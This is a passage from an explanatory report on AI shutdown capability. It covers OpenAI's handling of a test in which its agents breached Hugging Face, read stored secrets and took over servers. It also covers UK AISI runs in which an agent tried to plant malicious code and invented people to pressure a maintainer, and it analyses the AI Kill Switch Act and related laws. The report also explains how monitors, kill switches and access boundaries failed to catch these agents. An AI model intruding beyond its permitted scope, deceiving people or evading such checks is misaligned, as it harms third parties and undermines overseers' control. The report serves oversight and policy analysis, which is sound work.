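OpenAI also used records of the breach to test a second safeguard, a model that reviews commands needing extra permissions before they run and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. Because the check comes first, it could prevent harm that paging someone would be too slow to stop.

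### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new rule, a run that triggers one of the most severe alerts is stopped unless somebody can show within 30 minutes that it is safe. In June, the default was to let a run continue until somebody saw a reason to stop it.

On 19 July, staff would have had to pause the tests by 13:03 under the rule, given OpenAI's target of notifying them within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and another 30 minutes to decide. They began pausing the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets, starting at 14:43, and gained administrator control of a group of research servers. The rule would probably have prevented both if it had applied to this alarm, which came from a security tool and not from a monitor reading the agents' reasoning. An hour would still be too long to stop something like the PocketOS deletion, which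 took about nine seconds.

OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if the paged staff don't respond within a short time. This automatic kill switch with a human veto would protect against a missed page on a Sunday, when the July alarm came, but not against staff who respond and make the wrong decision. Other plans include decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, like Bostrom's fake network port, and tools to halt every test of a given type at once.

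On 2 September, OpenAI told House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that its engineers were working towards fully autonomous shutdown, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Casar called it deeply concerning that the company did not hand over the logs from July, which would let outsiders check the claim about the monitor.

Automation would have made the most difference in this incident to the decision on 27 June. About 8 days and 13 hours passed between the first theft of data from Hugging Face and when staff began stopping the tests. Less than 3 percent of that time came after the last alarm. A faster response to the last alarm would have protected OpenAI's servers but not Hugging Face, while an automatic stop in June could have protected both.

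### The UK AI Security Institute's July runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident two weeks later. Its agents had to solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

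About 8 percent of all runs included at least one such action. Mythos 5 took at least one in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol did in 1 of 35. These rates are a poor guide to how either model behaves elsewhere. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, some tasks were misconfigured so that they seemed to have no permitted solution, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

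In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

The agents acted between 25 and 28 July. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran, but on the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

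The main difference from OpenAI's case was the permitted area. AISI had deliberately given its agents access to the whole internet so that they could download tools, and none of them tried to break out of the test environment, so a switch that enforced this boundary would never have tripped. A list of approved sites would have been better, but the agent attacked the software project on GitHub, which is also an ordinary place to download tools. The boundary would have needed separate rules for reading and writing, for example allowing downloads but forbidding agents to create accounts or post messages.

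An alarm for unusual behaviour did trip, partly by luck. If the agent had not used Tor, AISI might have taken longer to notice. A trigger based on harm would have had little to measure, because the worst attempt failed.

Accounts, messages and files remained on other companies' systems after the runs were stopped. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there. AISI is now introducing tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

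### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives as H.R. 9917. The text posted by Lieu's office carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The breach may have affected when the sponsors introduced the bill, but it can't have shaped this text, which helps explain why the bill is poorly suited to the breach.

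The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. Read literally, the revenue test would leave out a new model until the year after it brought in $500 million. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could close this gap.

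Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring a graded set of responses:

- slowing the system or reducing its computing power
- disabling one capability
- suspending the system
- shutting it down
- moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

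A "covered incident" occurs if a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down, hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct. A "loss-of-control scenario" also counts, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own internal parameters without permission.

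The definition of losing control is very broad. A customer-service agent that gave away refunds to get better ratings would be pursuing an unintended goal, so its developer might have to report it. But the damage threshold is so high that the PocketOS deletion would fall far below it.

Once the department determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and then order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could also go to a federal appeals court.

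Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal the qualifying annual revenue of a company at the revenue threshold.

The bill requires companies to have an actuator but not an automatic trigger. People in the company and the government would detect problems and decide whether to shut a system down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the government would have no direct access to developers' servers, so the company's staff would have to carry out each order. The department could recommend automatic triggers in the voluntary standards it would have to publish within 180 days, but companies could ignore them.

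A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it to the department. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 4 August, 22 days after the intrusion ended.

### Why the testing exclusion matters

An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The breach of Hugging Face began in a structured test, and the model mainly responsible was not available to customers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore lists as an open question whether the bill would cover such an incident. Anadolu Agency concludes that the breach would not necessarily have triggered the law.

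A lawyer could argue the other way, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent inside another company's live systems is no longer in one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because it was commercially available and its agents took part in the breach with reduced safeguards. AISI's agents were also in a structured test when they approached real people.

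Some exclusion is reasonable because companies might test less if they had to report every time testers succeeded in provoking a model into resisting shutdown or hiding its abilities. Testers do this so that developers can correct the behavior. The bill could protect this work by excluding only conduct whose effects stay inside the test environment. It would then cover an intrusion into another company's systems regardless of what the agents were doing when it began, as long as the rules on covered companies and systems also included unreleased models.

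### The case for the bill and the case against it

The sponsors argue that no law requires developers to be able to intervene when a system behaves dangerously, even though these systems now take actions as well as answer questions. Their press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), says that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. This is a strong argument for clear legal authority, with conditions and a right of appeal, but a weaker one for requiring the technical ability to shut models down, since on this account those models were shut down.

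The press release also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. This indicates broad support for the idea, but it isn't evidence that this bill would work. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, compares it to the brakes that let cars go fast and expects companies that can stop their agents to win more customers.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, accepts that the breach raised legitimate concerns but doesn't think it justifies a government mandate. He says that by most accounts OpenAI's system "was directed to do something, and then did it", finding security flaws along the way. OpenAI's account, published a month later, contradicts part of this. It describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and nobody had told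 them to attack Hugging Face.

Thierer also thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with an intrusion. In this case, no official could have ordered a shutdown in time, because the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about three days and OpenAI didn't know that they were its own until a week after that. The power would be more useful against a danger that lasted for weeks, or a company that refused to act. The bill leaves out an automatic trigger, and Thierer's objection is also a reason to want one for fast intrusions.

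He expects the power to be misused or to create problems nobody can anticipate. The bill has some protections, such as the proportionality requirement, a report to Congress on each order, and court review. But a mistaken order would stay in force during the first appeal, so customers could lose the service for days. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but only when writing its rules on shutdown capability.

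His last objection is that companies would do only the minimum instead of "competing on safety". The annual rule updates could raise that minimum over time. It is hard to judge whether companies would do more without a law, but in July 2026, when OpenAI faced no such requirement, it was running its most relevant monitors on other work and not on the tests that went wrong.

### Other shutdown powers

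The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January 2027. If it didn't pass by then, the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Other measures differ mainly in who would decide to stop a system.

| Measure | Who decides on a stop | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
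| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | The company, or Homeland Security | In committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The company | Attempt at fast passage blocked on 16 September |
| California executive order | Left to later recommendations | Recommendations due by 16 November |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | Duties postponed to December 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | Powers available since 2 August |

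The Senate bill comes from John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that it would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but leave its use to the company. Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, so a single objection could block it. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

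On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that asks state agencies to report on whether a mandatory kill switch is feasible, but does not impose one (The Korea Times, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). On 23 September, his office announced the experts who would help with the order (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

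The order's reporting provisions may matter sooner than the switch. California's existing law, SB 53, sets a high bar for the incidents companies must report, and defines catastrophic risk by thresholds such as 50 or more deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The agencies are to recommend how to add loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer, and their proposals could lead to a special session of the legislature, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). But the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would as introduced bar states from placing new obligations on developers in areas including incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast.

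Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a machine's emergency stop. It requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so that the person overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Like an emergency stop, this depends on that person noticing the problem.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market. Most software agents run on such models. The Next Web describes this as the authority that the House bill is still trying to create, and reports that nobody outside knows whether the Commission has used it, because the EU's AI Office publishes nothing on the subject. The power is narrower than a shutdown, because a provider could withdraw a model from the European market and still run it elsewhere or inside its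 own laboratory. It is unsettled whether even the Act's duty to report serious incidents covers the breach of Hugging Face, since OpenAI never put the model mainly responsible on the market.
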